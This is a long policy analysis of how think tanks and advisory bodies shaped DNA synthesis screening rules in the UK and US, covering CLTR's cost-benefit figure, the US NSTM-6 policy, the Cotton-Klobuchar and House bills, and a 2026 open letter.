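No one is known to have caused a pandemic with DNA from a supplier, so CLTR had to estimate the chance of one without past cases. Critics of such analyses object that multiplying a guess by a very large loss produces a number that only appears to be based on measurement. People are poor at this kind of guess even when the question is much easier. The forecasters who predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial overestimated the success rate of beginners with AI by a factor of five. CLTR's result would no longer hold if its estimate were more than three and a half times too high.

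If the loss from a pandemic is large enough, the method can also justify almost any precaution against one, including precautions that compete for the same money. A benefit-cost ratio above one therefore does not show that screening is the best use of the next pound. UKHSA, the UK's public health agency, estimates that its own work brings £7.20 of benefit for every £1 spent, with a range of £5 to £21. That does not make the agency twice as good an investment as screening, because its figure averages results from 117 papers about health protection, while CLTR's depends on the chance of a new kind of attack. Each organisation also has an interest in the answer.

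Some burdens of screening are also easy to overlook. A researcher whose order is delayed loses time, and a small laboratory may drop a project rather than fill in forms. RAND's study for the EU therefore covers effects on research and innovation.

The usual reply is that ministers have to decide anyway. If they leave the guidance voluntary, they are implicitly judging that the danger does not justify the cost, and refusing to estimate the chance of an attack just hides that judgement. Hovde and colleagues add that the costs are modest and steady, while a successful attack would be irreversible. Rose had made a similar argument to the Lords in 2024, comparing spending on prevention to an insurance policy. People do insure their houses without knowing the odds of a fire, but the comparison fails because insurers know those odds.

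The reply is convincing about the method but not about the figure of £3.50, which looks more precise than it is. The break-even point is more useful because officials can't know the exact chance of an attack, but they can argue about whether it is above or below a threshold, which in the invented example is 1 in 2,500 a year. People with access to intelligence may be able to help judge this. If they think the chance could easily be 1 in 10,000, the economic case fails, however carefully CLTR worked out the costs.

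CLTR had also recommended a legal requirement two years before it published the analysis, so it was not surprising that the result favoured one. The RAND study is not a fully independent check on the general case for screening either, because Sentinel Bio commissioned it.

### The minister's answer

On 28 January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government what assessment it had made of CLTR's analysis. Lord Vallance gave the written answer for DSIT on 11 February (*Genetics*, Vallance, 2026). He said that DSIT regularly engaged with CLTR, a member of its Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, and had invited CLTR to present the analysis to officials and panel members in January.

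This is the strongest evidence in the case, because the government confirmed that it had asked to hear the work within about two months of its publication. CLTR also has regular access to government through its seat on the panel, which brings in outside experts to advise on policy for safe innovation in biotechnology. Vallance, the minister who answered the question, chairs the panel.

Vallance had been asked what the government thought of the analysis, but he did not say, and he neither accepted nor disputed the £3.50 figure. DSIT agreed that synthetic DNA was a "core building block" of the country's biological economy and said this was why it had published voluntary guidance. It would keep monitoring how many people followed the guidance and what effect it had. As of February 2026, DSIT was aware of CLTR's analysis but had not changed its policy.

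Outside the UK, the Public Health Agency of Canada listed a webinar on 9 March 2026 with almost the same title as CLTR's report.

### From guidance towards a law

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), an implementation report dated 14 July, includes an ambition to decide within the next twelve months whether the screening guidance should have a statutory footing. Ministers would also look at options for legislation "as soon as parliamentary time allows", including laws to reduce the risks from AI-enabled biology. A year earlier, the government had committed only to implementing the guidance.

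That is a real but limited change. The government promised to make a decision without saying which way it would go, and it described that promise as an ambition. The phrase "as soon as parliamentary time allows" also sets no deadline for a bill. The same report proposes a review of whether guidance on human genomic data should become law, so officials may have been following a general approach of trying voluntary rules before deciding whether to enforce them. CLTR's staged plan fits that approach, but officials could have reached it without CLTR.

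The report instead points to a DSIT survey of people in the field about their use of the guidance, and says the findings would inform changes to the UK's approach. This was probably the survey that DSIT carried out with RAND Europe, which has also worked with CLTR on a ranking of biological AI tools. The survey asked users and suppliers about their current practice and what made screening harder or easier. Participation was voluntary, and the organisers promised that nobody would suffer for admitting to little or no screening. That should have encouraged honest answers, but suppliers that do not screen may still have been less likely to reply, which would make the guidance look more successful than it was.

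The government also appears to be approaching CLTR's fourth step without finishing the second and third. On screening, the July report lists the survey and a technical exchange with the EU, but no shared databases or performance tests for screening tools. The government could still introduce these alongside a legal duty. If it imposes the duty without them, suppliers would have to screen without an agreed standard, which is the problem Rose described in 2024.

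In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that ministers were planning to go further and were considering new legislation on biological weapons or an amendment to existing law. Suppliers would have to confirm that their customers were legitimate and tell the authorities about warning signs such as a worrying sequence. The story, which The Straits Times carried as *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, cited unnamed people familiar with the discussions. A government spokesperson said only that it was "actively weighing at all times what more may be needed", and that the UK had been the second country to publish screening guidance and was "not standing still".

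By then Andy Burnham had replaced the prime minister whose government made the July commitment. The Straits Times reported that he took a harder line on AI than his predecessor but had disbanded DSIT. That department had held CLTR's workshop, written the guidance and invited CLTR to present its analysis. Burnham promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to the Cabinet. CLTR may therefore have lost its closest contacts just as its recommendation came nearer to adoption.

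By early December 2026 the new government had announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, but it had not announced a decision on statutory footing or a bill. The guidance remains voluntary, and the twelve months the previous government allowed for a decision end in July 2027. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* calls countries that rely mainly on guidance and voluntary standards "partial adopters" of screening, and the UK still fits that description.

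### Who else was pushing

Suppliers had wanted the same rules to apply to all of them since before the Lords hearing. In 2026 some of the pressure became public, mostly in the US. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a June open letter that called for compulsory screening there, supported by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The letter was addressed to US legislators, but British ministers deal with the same companies, and it appeared a month before their July commitment. One signatory argued in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a rule without audits or penalties is really voluntary guidance, an argument that would also apply to a British law.

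American policy affects the UK directly because so much of the market is in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that rules on access to the US market may spread screening to other countries without any treaty. A British supplier that wants American customers would have to meet American standards whatever Parliament decided, so a British law would add less cost and less safety than it otherwise would. The White House released a new national screening policy on 5 November 2026, so British officials can now align with a current American text or wait for others to test it.

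The limits of acting alone weaken the case for a British law. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, and The Straits Times noted that UK rules can achieve little without coordination with other centres of production. CLTR answered in 2024 that other countries often follow the UK and the US. That may be true, but any benefit from their example is much harder to include in a cost-benefit analysis than the cost to a British supplier.

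News about AI probably influenced the timing. The Straits Times linked the plans to months of warnings from scientists and companies, including a call in June by Anthropic's chief executive for compulsory outside testing of AI models, and to reports that researchers had used AI to create new viruses. Officials also had their own concerns about the technology. The July report states that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are developing faster than policy can adapt and are giving more people access to the skills for high-risk research.

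Another influence, unrelated to AI, was an inquiry into the 2024 killings in Southport, which recommended tighter control of hazardous materials. The July report includes a promise to consider regulating plants from which people can extract lethal toxins. A government already considering new controls on one route to a biological weapon may find it easier to add controls on another.

### How strong the proof is

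CLTR's cost-benefit analysis meets the standard for documented use, because the department invited CLTR to present it and a minister answered a question about it in Parliament. The workshop and the seat on the advisory panel also show a long record of contact. Few think tanks can point to as much evidence in public documents.

The evidence that CLTR changed the policy is weaker. The timing supports it, since the government moved from implementing the guidance to considering a law within six months of hearing the analysis. But suppliers, Millett and American officials had all called for something similar, and CLTR and its figures do not appear in the July report's passage on screening. Most likely, CLTR helped keep a law under consideration and gave officials an economic argument for it, while events and other countries made it urgent. Ministers might well have considered a law without CLTR,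 perhaps later.

The £3.50 figure could eventually provide better evidence of CLTR's influence because it is specific to CLTR's work, unlike a general call for screening. UK governments normally publish an assessment of the expected costs and benefits alongside a bill that imposes costs on business. If the assessment for a DNA screening bill used CLTR's estimates, it would show that the government had made CLTR's analysis part of its own case for the law.

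## The US national policy on DNA order screening

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It requires anyone who receives federal life-sciences money to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Several think tanks had asked for its main features. But a government advisory board had proposed the central idea twenty years earlier, so it is hard to credit the policy to any of the groups that later repeated the idea.

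### Advice in 2006, guidance in 2010

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, by three RAND researchers, begins its account in 2002, when scientists in New York State showed they could make a working virus from synthetic DNA. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that suppliers screen every order, that the government license DNA-making equipment, and that a clearinghouse investigate suspicious orders. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of a dangerous virus's genome for delivery to a house in London.

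That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the US government make common standards for screening, records and customer checks compulsory, and tie federal funding to the use of suppliers that complied. In response, the government convened a working group of officials, who preferred voluntary guidelines because these could be updated as the science changed and would not require a new regulator. *Double-Edged DNA*, an early policy analysis in Issues in Science and Technology, also favoured voluntary rules because regulations are slow to write and hard to change. A 2007 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and CSIS set out options, including making suppliers screen orders with approved software, but did not choose between them.

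The US health department, HHS, issued its voluntary guidance in October 2010. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, it was the first such guidance from any national government. *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) includes HHS's response to 22 outside comments on its draft. The advisory board's report counts as documented use because the government set up a working group to answer it. The board had asked for compulsory standards, but the government adopted voluntary ones.

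Voluntary rules left suppliers free to compete by screening less. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers announced a cheaper screening method that used no human analysts. Critics said it would be less effective than what many firms already did, and the companies withdrew it within months. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that the price of making a gene keeps falling while the cost of screening stays about the same. Gronvall wanted all federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that followed the guidelines, so that screening would attract customers.

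HHS revised its guidance in 2023 but kept it voluntary. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office, ASPR, HHS asked customers and resellers, as well as suppliers, to check who received sequences of concern, and asked makers of benchtop synthesizers to build in screening.

### Fifteen months without a replacement

In April 2024, the White House science office, OSTP, released a framework that tied screening to federal research money, as Biden's 2023 order on AI had required. But it relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. *Providers* (2025), a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains that a supplier had to sign a statement and either post it on a public website or give it to the customer and the funding agency.

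*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two planned stages of screening. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to check sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (letters of genetic code) against official lists of dangerous agents. From 13 October 2026, the threshold would fall to 50. Suppliers would also have to look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they do not come from a listed agent.

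President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin. The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and strengthen enforcement. It also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding. OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months.

Meanwhile, it was unclear whether the old framework still applied. The RAND researchers wrote that the executive order had countermanded it. ASPR's official page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, stated only that agencies would revise or replace the framework, and that notice was still up in September 2026. Eurofins Genomics, a large supplier, was still attesting that it complied with the framework in September 2025, according to its *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*.

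The second stage caused more trouble. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) treated the October date as binding and warned that suppliers would soon have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. The government had promised to publish guidance on how to do this before the deadline, but with eleven days left it had published none. NSTM-6 replaced the framework 23 days after the deadline, so suppliers that had prepared for the second stage may have spent money on a standard that was in force only for that time, if at all.

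Suppliers that ignored the framework had no such costs, which added to the competitive advantage Rose had described to the Lords. For that reason, the head of one DNA company, writing in The Scientist, asked for enforceable national rules. There is no public count of how many orders went unscreened because of the delay.

Hopkins, who works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, adds that cuts to staff and budgets stalled biosecurity policy work at HHS. The delay may therefore have happened because officials had too few people to act on the advice they were getting, not because they had rejected it.

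### How the new policy works

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published a week after the policy, gives the fullest account of its terms. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another institution, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screening system that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

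NIST, the US standards agency, has the most work to do. It will write the standards for screening and for verifying customers, test screeners and suppliers with red-team exercises, and maintain the list and algorithm that determine what counts as a sequence of concern. That addresses part of Ram's complaint, because suppliers will no longer have to decide for themselves which functions are dangerous. But an error in the list or algorithm could affect every certified supplier at once.

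| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | The same |
| Proof that a supplier screens | Its own signed statement | Certification, with a screener that NIST has verified |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
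| Reports to the authorities | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly |

The main change from Biden's framework is that someone other than the supplier will check whether the screening works. The framework had already planned the threshold of 50 nucleotides, which will now come fully into force about a year later than planned because the new policy takes effect in phases that end in October 2027.

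The reporting rule could cause friction because most people who order a sequence of concern are probably doing legitimate work, such as vaccine research. Verified screeners will send flagged orders straight to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. According to the RAND history, suppliers have long struggled to balance reporting warning signs against keeping customers' trust and protecting their intellectual property. How often honest researchers are reported to the FBI will depend on how many harmless orders the screeners flag and on the procedures that NIST has yet to write.

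An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. Compliance also affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university with hundreds of laboratories therefore has a strong reason to take the choice of supplier away from individual scientists. Central purchasing would help the policy work, since a purchasing office can check a supplier's certification more reliably than a busy student can.

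### Buyers and machines that the policy misses

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises reactions that *Science* collected from biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, who had packed the White House test tubes, also welcomed the policy but found some key wording vague, including the rule on sequence length.

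The policy's most obvious gap is that it exempts private buyers. NTI notes that the policy says agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but finds no mechanism for doing so. Executive Order 14292 had set a more ambitious goal. Only Congress can close the gap, as CSET had noted about Biden's order. Bills in Congress would do so, and in June GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) called for mandatory screening.

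The gap is hard to measure. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. But the policy applies to purchases, and Hopkins reports that most of these come from drug companies, universities and contract research firms. Drug companies mostly spend their own money, so the share of orders outside the policy could be much larger than a quarter. The danger depends on whether suppliers also screen customers the policy does not cover, so neither share measures it.

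Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen orders from private customers too. This is plausible for suppliers that serve both universities and private customers, since they might find one screening system cheaper than two. NTI points out that nothing requires this and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Hopkins reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. The policy may therefore improve screening mainly at companies that already do it.

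Gronvall raised a different problem, that the policy's rule on benchtop synthesizers, which NTI regards as one of its strengths, applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require them to, so the benefit will come slowly, as laboratories replace their equipment.

Gronvall also objected that the policy applies only in the United States and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Consistent with this, when she argued for tying screening to federal research money, she said it would be only a partial solution.

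### Whether NIST and laboratories can do the work

Endy doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much in so little time. The policy, as quoted by NTI, makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". The phases run for 340 days, and the rest of the policy depends on NIST finishing its part. A supplier cannot use a verified screener until NIST has verified one, and a grantee cannot buy from a certified supplier until one exists. If NIST falls behind, agencies will have to postpone the rule or leave researchers with very few places to buy DNA.

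NIST can build on earlier work. Hopkins lists a NIST publication on screening from August 2024 and a project it announced that February with a non-profit, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), to develop safety tools for synthetic biology. EBRC's *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening* explains that many suppliers screened orders but had no tools to evaluate how well their systems performed. Hopkins warns that without validated performance measures, compulsory screening could become a formality. She thinks reliable methods are now emerging, but that requiring outside screening services too quickly could shrink the market. Large suppliers can comply more easily than small ones, so a rushed policy could also protect them from competition.

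AI-designed sequences make it even harder to screen orders by their similarity to known threats, so NIST will have to keep revising its standards after October 2027.

Besides the new screening policy, research institutions face a policy on high-risk life-sciences research, which the government released in July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that it bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that could make a biological agent more harmful, with serious consequences for society. The policy also restricts some international projects. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said researchers, institutions and funders would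 be accountable for evaluating and reporting such work.

The July policy replaces rules based mainly on a list of pathogens with a judgement about what an experiment could lead to. Such a judgement can cover new dangers that a list would miss, but it is harder to check, and two universities may judge the same experiment differently. Institutions must assess all their proposed and current life-sciences research, set up a new review structure, appoint a responsible official and train researchers every year. Agencies had up to 120 days to issue instructions, so universities were still waiting for some of them when the DNA policy appeared.

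Esvelt expects the DNA policy to create much more work for institutions' biosafety officers, many of whom will presumably have to deal with the July policy as well. Mistakes under either policy carry similar penalties, including up to five years without federal money. The objection that the rules require more than people can yet carry out is therefore strongest for universities and small suppliers. Large suppliers already screen orders and have wanted enforceable rules for years.

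The White House had grounds not to wait longer. Suppliers had just been through 15 months of uncertainty, and a fixed date gives them a reason to invest. But the date will be credible only if NIST gets enough money to meet it.

### What outside groups had asked for

Several groups had published advice before the policy appeared. In July 2025, just before the deadline for a new framework, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*. ARI proposed replacing suppliers' own statements with outside checks, applying the rule to whole institutions rather than individual projects, and having Congress put it into law so that a change of president would not undo it. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem*, published in February 2025, came out of EBRC's project on measuring screening.

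In June 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a strategy by Monrad and colleagues at the funder Sentinel Bio. It sets four targets for 2030. The two numerical targets are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

The table compares these proposals, and earlier ones from Johns Hopkins and NTI, with NTI's account of the policy.

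| Recommendation | Author and date | In NSTM-6? |
|---|---|---|
| Make federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen | Gronvall, Johns Hopkins, before 2024 | Adopted, as in the 2024 framework |
| Keep the 2024 framework | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, March 2025 | Partly: the White House replaced it but kept the funding condition |
| Strengthen the framework | NTI, 2025 | Adopted |
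| Create better ways to measure how well screening works | EBRC, February 2025 | Adopted, as a task for NIST |
| Replace suppliers' own statements with outside checks | ARI, July 2025 | Adopted |
| Cover whole institutions | ARI, July 2025 | Partly: one researcher's violation can count against the institution |
| Put the requirement into law | ARI, July 2025 | Not adopted; only Congress can do this |
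| More than 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers | Institute for Progress, June 2026 | Partly: no duty on suppliers without federally funded customers |
| 90% of suppliers pass realistic tests | Institute for Progress, June 2026 | Partly: NIST will run tests |
| Keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through | Institute for Progress, June 2026 | Not adopted, as far as is known |
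| Keep DNA cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers | Institute for Progress, June 2026 | Too early to tell |

The policy at least partly adopts most of these recommendations, but many were general, and several groups wanted the same things. The advisory board had recommended the funding condition in 2006, and the 2007 report had listed approved screening software as an option. The aim of keeping attackers unsure is more distinctive, and it is the one with no known counterpart in the policy. Certification works against that aim to some extent, because grantees must be able to tell which suppliers are certified.

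ARI's call for outside checks is the closest match among the proposals sent to OSTP. It came about 16 months before the policy and addressed a specific weakness in the old framework. But Executive Order 14292 had already required stronger enforcement two months before ARI wrote, and checking suppliers' claims about themselves is an obvious way to provide it. Officials most likely took the penalties from the order rather than from any of these groups, because the July research policy, which carries out the same order, has very similar ones.

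The evidence of influence is stronger for EBRC than for the other groups. EBRC worked with NIST, the most important agency here, on the fairly technical problem of measuring screening more than two years before the White House gave NIST the job. That work plausibly helped officials believe NIST could set and test standards, but the White House may have chosen NIST simply because it already sets standards.

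For the other groups, the evidence of influence is that the policy's text resembles what they published, and the resemblance is mostly weak. In no known public document does the White House credit any of them with a provision of NSTM-6. The Institute for Progress had the least time to influence the policy, because its strategy appeared ten months after the policy was due, when officials may already have settled much of the text.

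Outside advice also does little to explain the policy's timing. Most of the recommendations in the table were available by July 2025, but the White House didn't release the policy until November 2026. ChinaTalk suggests that the administration gave biosecurity little attention after promising a new framework, and that incidents involving advanced AI models in 2026 then made the risks seem less theoretical. If so, the groups helped prepare a policy that officials could use, but officials finished it because of the incidents.

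## Bills to make DNA order screening compulsory in the US and the EU

NSTM-6 applies to people who spend federal research money, and only Congress can extend its rules to everyone else. In 2026 members of both chambers introduced bills to make suppliers to the US market screen DNA orders, and the EU was considering a similar law. None had passed by early December. Policy groups supplied arguments, figures and signatures for the US bills. The evidence of influence is clearest for the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which the Senate bill names.

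### What the two US bills would require

US Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. The bill would cover anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to customers in the United States, including foreign companies, as well as makers and resellers of benchtop synthesizers. Its text does not mention AI, although Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026) lists AI-designed genes among the lawmakers' concerns.

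The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would then review them at least every two years. It would keep a list of sequences of concern, with a fast procedure for provisional additions. Suppliers would check orders against the list and verify that customers are who they say they are and have a legitimate purpose. They would also share information about suspect orders, in a form that protects privacy, to stop customers from hiding a dangerous sequence by splitting it among several companies.

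Audits would include red-team tests at random intervals, using methods that NIST would help develop. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem, after which it could lose its approved status. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. The penalty clause mistakenly refers to a subparagraph that does not exist.

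Representatives August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 10197 on 31 August. *CEO Innovation Policy Update 09.04.26* (2026), from the Massachusetts trade group MassBio, lists duties much like those in S. 3741: customer checks, screening against a federal list, independent reviews and rules for benchtop machines. The House bill would also make suppliers keep records and report suspected misuse, which S. 3741 does not explicitly require. Records would help investigators trace a dangerous order that screening had missed.

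NTI wants Congress to merge the bills and to cover sales to foreign customers too. As written, S. 3741 would not apply to an American company that sold only abroad.

### The commission that the Senate bill cites

Senator Todd Young chairs NSCEB, and Congress appoints its members, who include serving senators and representatives. Unlike think tank staff, these legislators can introduce and vote on bills based on their own advice. In June 2024, NSCEB's *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* proposed baseline standards for any supplier based in the United States or shipping to it, with exercises to test them.

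The commission went further in its main report, published in April 2025. The section *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* criticizes the government for taking 13 years to update its screening guidance and for scattering responsibility among several agencies. It suggests a new body, probably in the Commerce Department, to enforce screening, gradually take over other biosecurity rules and test new methods in a controlled "sandbox".

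S. 3741 adopts part of this plan. Commerce would write and enforce the screening rules, and NIST would set up a sandbox. The bill would not create the new body, but it would give the White House science office 90 days to assess federal biosecurity oversight and draw up a plan. The office would then report on whether a new body is necessary.

The bill names the commission among those whose studies had already found gaps in oversight, which documents the use of its work. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) wrote in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, a Federation of American Scientists commentary, that the commission's recommendation had partly inspired the bill. The commission itself wrote in its June newsletter only that the bill "reflects components" of its recommendation (NSCEB, 2026).

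The commission belongs to the legislative branch, so Congress is largely using its own advice. But some of the ideas came from outside researchers. The commission's report cites three of their earlier publications, the oldest from 2022, to support its proposal for a new body. The idea can be traced from a journal article to the commission and then to a bill, though so far the bill only proposes a study of it.

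Two Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Ed Markey, proposed compulsory screening before the commission did, when they introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act in 2023. According to ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, a briefing paper on the later bill, theirs was the first to propose it.

The commission also promotes its recommendations by publishing draft bills for legislators to use. By NSCEB's own count, which includes partial matches, 32 bipartisan bills had contained its recommendations and 26 provisions had become law by August 2026. Some outside evidence suggests that legislators use its work. National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026) reports that two House committee chairs wrote to three agencies in September to ask whether they had carried out the commission's recommendations. But NSCEB loses its legal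 authority on 31 December 2026, just before a new Congress begins.

### Briefing papers and a borrowed British figure

In its July 2025 advice to the White House, ARI asked for "conformity assessments" that included audits and red-team tests of both sequences and customers, and suggested that NIST develop them. S. 3741 contains a "conformity assessment system" with audits, red-team tests and support from NIST. The wording is fairly close, but conformity assessment is a standard term in NIST's field, and NSCEB had called for stress tests a year before ARI did.

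ARI's briefing paper gives exact dollar amounts for the bill's penalties but dates the Act to 2025, although the senators introduced it in 2026. ARI may have worked from an earlier draft, which would suggest contact with the sponsors' offices, or it may have made a mistake. The paper also puts the number of people who could engineer a pandemic virus at about 100,000, while Hovde and colleagues, two of whom work for ARI, put it at about 30,000. Neither paper explains the difference, and a congressional aide who read only one would have a very different idea of the threat from an aide who read only the other.

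Hovde and colleagues published their paper on 28 January 2026, the day before the senators introduced S. 3741. They took the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's British figure of £3.50 for every £1 spent and expected "broadly similar findings in the US", reasoning that few factors in the calculation are specific to Britain and that larger American suppliers can spread fixed costs over more orders. The third author, Anemone Franz, is a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets.

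The ratio could well be higher in the United States. A pandemic would cost a larger economy more, and an American law would cover more of the world's suppliers, so it might prevent a larger share of attacks. However, the British analysis compared a law with voluntary guidance, whereas a rule already required federally funded American researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. Hovde and colleagues treat this as a reason a law would cost little, but it also means a law would add less safety. NSTM-6 has since strengthened the rule, so anyone who quotes the ratio now needs to compare a law with the stronger rule.

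The costs may also be larger than the ratio suggests. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy that the Institute for Progress published with Sentinel Bio, puts the British net benefit at £150 million a year over 20 years. Combined with the ratio, this implies costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million. Those costs are high for a country with few DNA manufacturers. Hovde and colleagues value the entire US market at $1.6 billion in 2024, so American costs several times as high as Britain's would be a noticeable share of sales. "Modest" is therefore a generous description of the costs, even though customers and government would presumably bear some of them and the market may grow almost sixfold by 2034.

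The British result is therefore a good reason to do an American analysis, but it can't replace one. It also depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. S. 3741 contains no estimate of costs and benefits, and there is no public evidence that its sponsors relied on the British estimate.

### The open letter of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, published *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter it had helped to organise. The letter had 69 original signatories. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, the Nobel laureate David Baker, former defence officials and the directors of several policy groups. Sayash Kapoor, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, also signed.

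The wording helps explain how such a mixed group could agree. The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening does not depend on a particular view of AI. They asked Congress to act that session and to require both screening and record-keeping.

Only eight of the 69 people on the list worked for DNA manufacturers, and all eight were from three companies, Twist, Ansa and ATUM. Hovde and colleagues name four companies that control much of the bulk market, and of these only Twist had an executive on the original list. They say that many in the industry favour a mandate, but they base this on interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken out for legislation. Some suppliers want to be regulated, but neither source shows whether most do.

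At least two signatories also had a commercial interest, because they work for companies that develop screening tools and would gain customers from a mandate. AI companies can support screening at little cost to themselves, because another industry pays for it.

The letter cannot have prompted S. 3741, which was introduced four months earlier. It may have influenced the House bill, H.R. 10197, which appeared less than three months after the letter and contains the record-keeping duty that the signatories wanted and S. 3741 lacks. The shared provision does not prove influence, however, and a government advisory board had already recommended common standards for records in 2006.

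Other groups had backed the Senate bill much earlier. NTI endorsed it, and Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised it on 5 February. The Hopkins centre had argued in a one-page briefing in April 2025 that all suppliers should screen orders (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025)). These statements show legislators that a bill has support, but they are weak evidence of who shaped its contents.

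### The 2030 strategy and its 80% target

The Institute for Progress published its strategy on the same day as the letter. The strategy has four goals for 2030, and the most directly relevant to the bills is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers.

The 80% goal is based on the idea that screening can help even if some suppliers don't do it. Sentinel Bio and Rocco Casagrande, the biochemist who had briefed the White House in 2023, modelled an attacker who places an order, may be caught, and may try again. They found that raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but that the benefit rises quickly above 50 or 60%.

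A simplified version shows why. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, e the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and r the chance that a blocked attacker tries again. If the attacker picks suppliers at random, then

chance of obtaining the DNA = (1 − c × e) ÷ (1 − c × e × r)

The table uses invented numbers, with screening that works 90% of the time.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance of success if half of blocked attackers try again | Chance of success if nine in ten try again |
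|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% |

Partial screening helps more as coverage grows, but its value depends heavily on whether a blocked attacker gives up or gets arrested, and nobody has good data on that. If the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen, coverage below 100% offers little protection. The strategy compares screening to hidden trackers in cars, which cut thefts sharply in some American cities although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is less reassuring when the attacker is determined, because such an attacker needs to succeed only once.

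How close the goal is depends on whether one counts orders or companies. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened, which would mean 80% are already screened. But the goal is defined by companies, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* found that only a small fraction of more than 700 suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Companies are the better measure here, because an attacker can order from a small one that doesn't screen.

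According to the strategy, about 70% of suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, China and the EU. Even if all of them screened their orders, fewer than 80% of suppliers worldwide would be screening unless enough suppliers elsewhere did so too.

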